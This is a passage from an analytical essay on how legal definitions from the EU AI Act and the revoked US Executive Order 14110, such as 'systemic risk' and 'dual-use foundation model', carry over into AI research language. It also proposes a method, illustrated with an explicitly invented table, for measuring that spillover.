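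They also object to the condition that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, because large-scale discrimination violates people's dignity even when its economic effect is hard to trace. They recommend reading "Union market" broadly, as a market that includes the rights the EU protects, until legislators delete the phrase. They point out that the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess systemic risks, contains neither restriction.

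They test the definition on discrimination, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and environmental damage. Hallucinations best support their argument, because better models generally hallucinate less. One study they cite measured rates of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for GPT-4. The risk is therefore hardly specific to the most advanced models, unless one argues that their errors are more convincing and so do more harm. Yet false information at that scale could damage public trust in a way that is hard to undo.

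Their treatment of discrimination is less convincing. They admit that the evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed, but still conclude that the risk is specific to advanced models, partly because more people use them. But the number of users is a measure of reach, and the Act requires a risk specific to capabilities. Another weakness is that their framework classifies all three of their test cases as systemic risks. It excludes isolated errors, such as a wrong birthday, but a regulator with limited staff would need more help deciding what to leave out.

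The legislators' best reply is that they were deciding which companies should carry expensive duties, not describing systemic risk, and that a law has to limit whom it covers. Hacker and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that legislators may limit the duties to some models to spare small companies, give everyone a clear rule or concentrate enforcement where the danger is greatest. But they object that the limit belongs in the rules on coverage, and that putting it in the definition implies that other models can't create systemic risk.

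A defender could answer that a definition written "for the purposes of this Regulation" does not imply this. Changing the definition would also change providers' obligations, because it determines which providers must assess risks and which risks they must assess. If legislators dropped "specific to", the developer of an advanced model would have to assess and reduce dangers that any cheap model poses equally. That might be worthwhile for hallucinations, but it would achieve little where a person who wants to do harm can switch to the cheap model.

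The legislators' position is defensible as legal drafting, but the Act's definition is a poor guide for researchers to what systemic risk is, and Hacker and colleagues give good reasons not to use it that way. Researchers who study how failures spread between connected models need a term for that, and the Act's definition leaves it out.

### "Dual-use foundation model" after its order was revoked

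If researchers use a legal term only because it is in law, they should stop using it once that law is revoked. "Dual-use foundation model" is a rare test of this, because President Biden defined it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The definition began almost exactly as Stanford's had, with a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision. It added that the model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and must be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify to do them well. The examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. Companies developing such models had to report to the government, though at first only if training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

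Barrett and colleagues kept the term "dual-use foundation model" in their January 2025 profile, and explained in a footnote that they had finished writing before the order was revoked. Keeping the term shows only that they didn't rewrite a finished document. Sun and colleagues still listed the order's definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" in March 2026, although they gave the wrong year for the revocation. They were surveying definitions, and a survey can include ones that nobody has applied for a long time. Neither paper is evidence that researchers adopted "dual-use foundation model" as a working term after the revocation.

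Parts of the order have lasted better than the label. California's legislators put the order's threshold into SB 53, including the words "integer or floating-point operations", and the researchers who mapped twenty jurisdictions then took it from SB 53. The order's three examples of danger also resemble three of the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. In each case another authority adopted the content, or at least came to the same view, so this doesn't show that a stipulation can last on its own.

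The term is also a poor test in some respects. It had legal force for less than fifteen months, which gave researchers little time to adopt it. They also lost very little by dropping it, because they could use the popular term "frontier model", which Barrett and colleagues treated as roughly equivalent. If California repealed SB 53, "critical safety incident" would be a better test, because no everyday research term covers the same set of events.

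### How to measure spillover

These documents show what researchers can do with a legal term, but not how often they do it. No published study seems to count legal terms in AI research papers before and after a law and separate quoting a term from using it. Several studies do part of this.

*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) compares texts from before and after the Act and finds a clear shift from ethical aspirations to enforcement, documentation and risk assessment. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) finds the same shift from 2018 to 2025, and also finds that international bodies outside the EU write more about "AI governance" and less about compliance. But both studies examine policy documents, and we would expect officials to use the vocabulary of their own law.

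*AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) counts keywords in research papers, which are a more suitable set of texts. "Risk" and "privacy" are among the most frequent keywords, but a count of the word "risk" can't show which meaning an author intended.

*How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) comes closest in method, though it compares students' essays from an online course before and after the release of ChatGPT. Mentions of "AI Act" became 2.77 times as frequent, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the students could name the law without using any of its terms. Mentions of the image generator Midjourney rose by a factor of 2.63, but this was not statistically significant. Rare terms can produce such a result, and legal terms are rare in technical papers, so a study of them would need a great many papers.

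A sound study would need a "before" period that ends by 2021, when researchers could first read drafts of the Act, because papers written after that could already have borrowed its terms. It would also need comparison terms, such as "catastrophic risk", because the whole field has grown and researchers write more about danger than they used to. Many researchers now write with chatbots, so a phrase might also become more common because chatbots use it often.

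Most of the work would be sorting each occurrence by hand, preferably with two people who don't know the paper's date. The table shows why the sorting is needed, using invented figures for "systemic risk" in 2,000 safety papers from each period.

| Papers in which "systemic risk" | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| appears only in quoting or discussing the Act | 0 | 90 |
| has the financial sense or just means "very large risk" | 38 | 40 |
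| means a risk specific to advanced capabilities | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

A simple search could overstate the law's effect. It would show that the term had become four times as common, but 90 of the 160 later papers only discuss the Act. Among the rest, the share using the legal sense rises from 5 per cent (2 of 40) to 43 per cent (30 of 70). That would still be substantial spillover, though only 1.5 per cent of all the papers would show it, and the older senses would be no less common than before.

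The sorters would need to look for conditions that the law added. For "general-purpose AI model", one sign would be a paper that excludes a model because people use it only for research. For "frontier model", one sign would be a paper that uses the 10^26 threshold even though it isn't about California. An easy way to start would be to repeat The Future Society's review with 28 definitions written since 2025, because the earlier review already provides a baseline.

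The study would also have to separate out papers by researchers who may be bound by the law, including those at companies that must comply and possibly some academics. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that the Act's exemptions fit AI research badly and leave researchers exposed to legal duties, for instance when they share their work. It also says the Act is more likely than not to influence research. If a doctoral student describes her model in the Act's terms because she is afraid of being its "provider", she is complying with the law as she understands it, and her paper should be counted separately.
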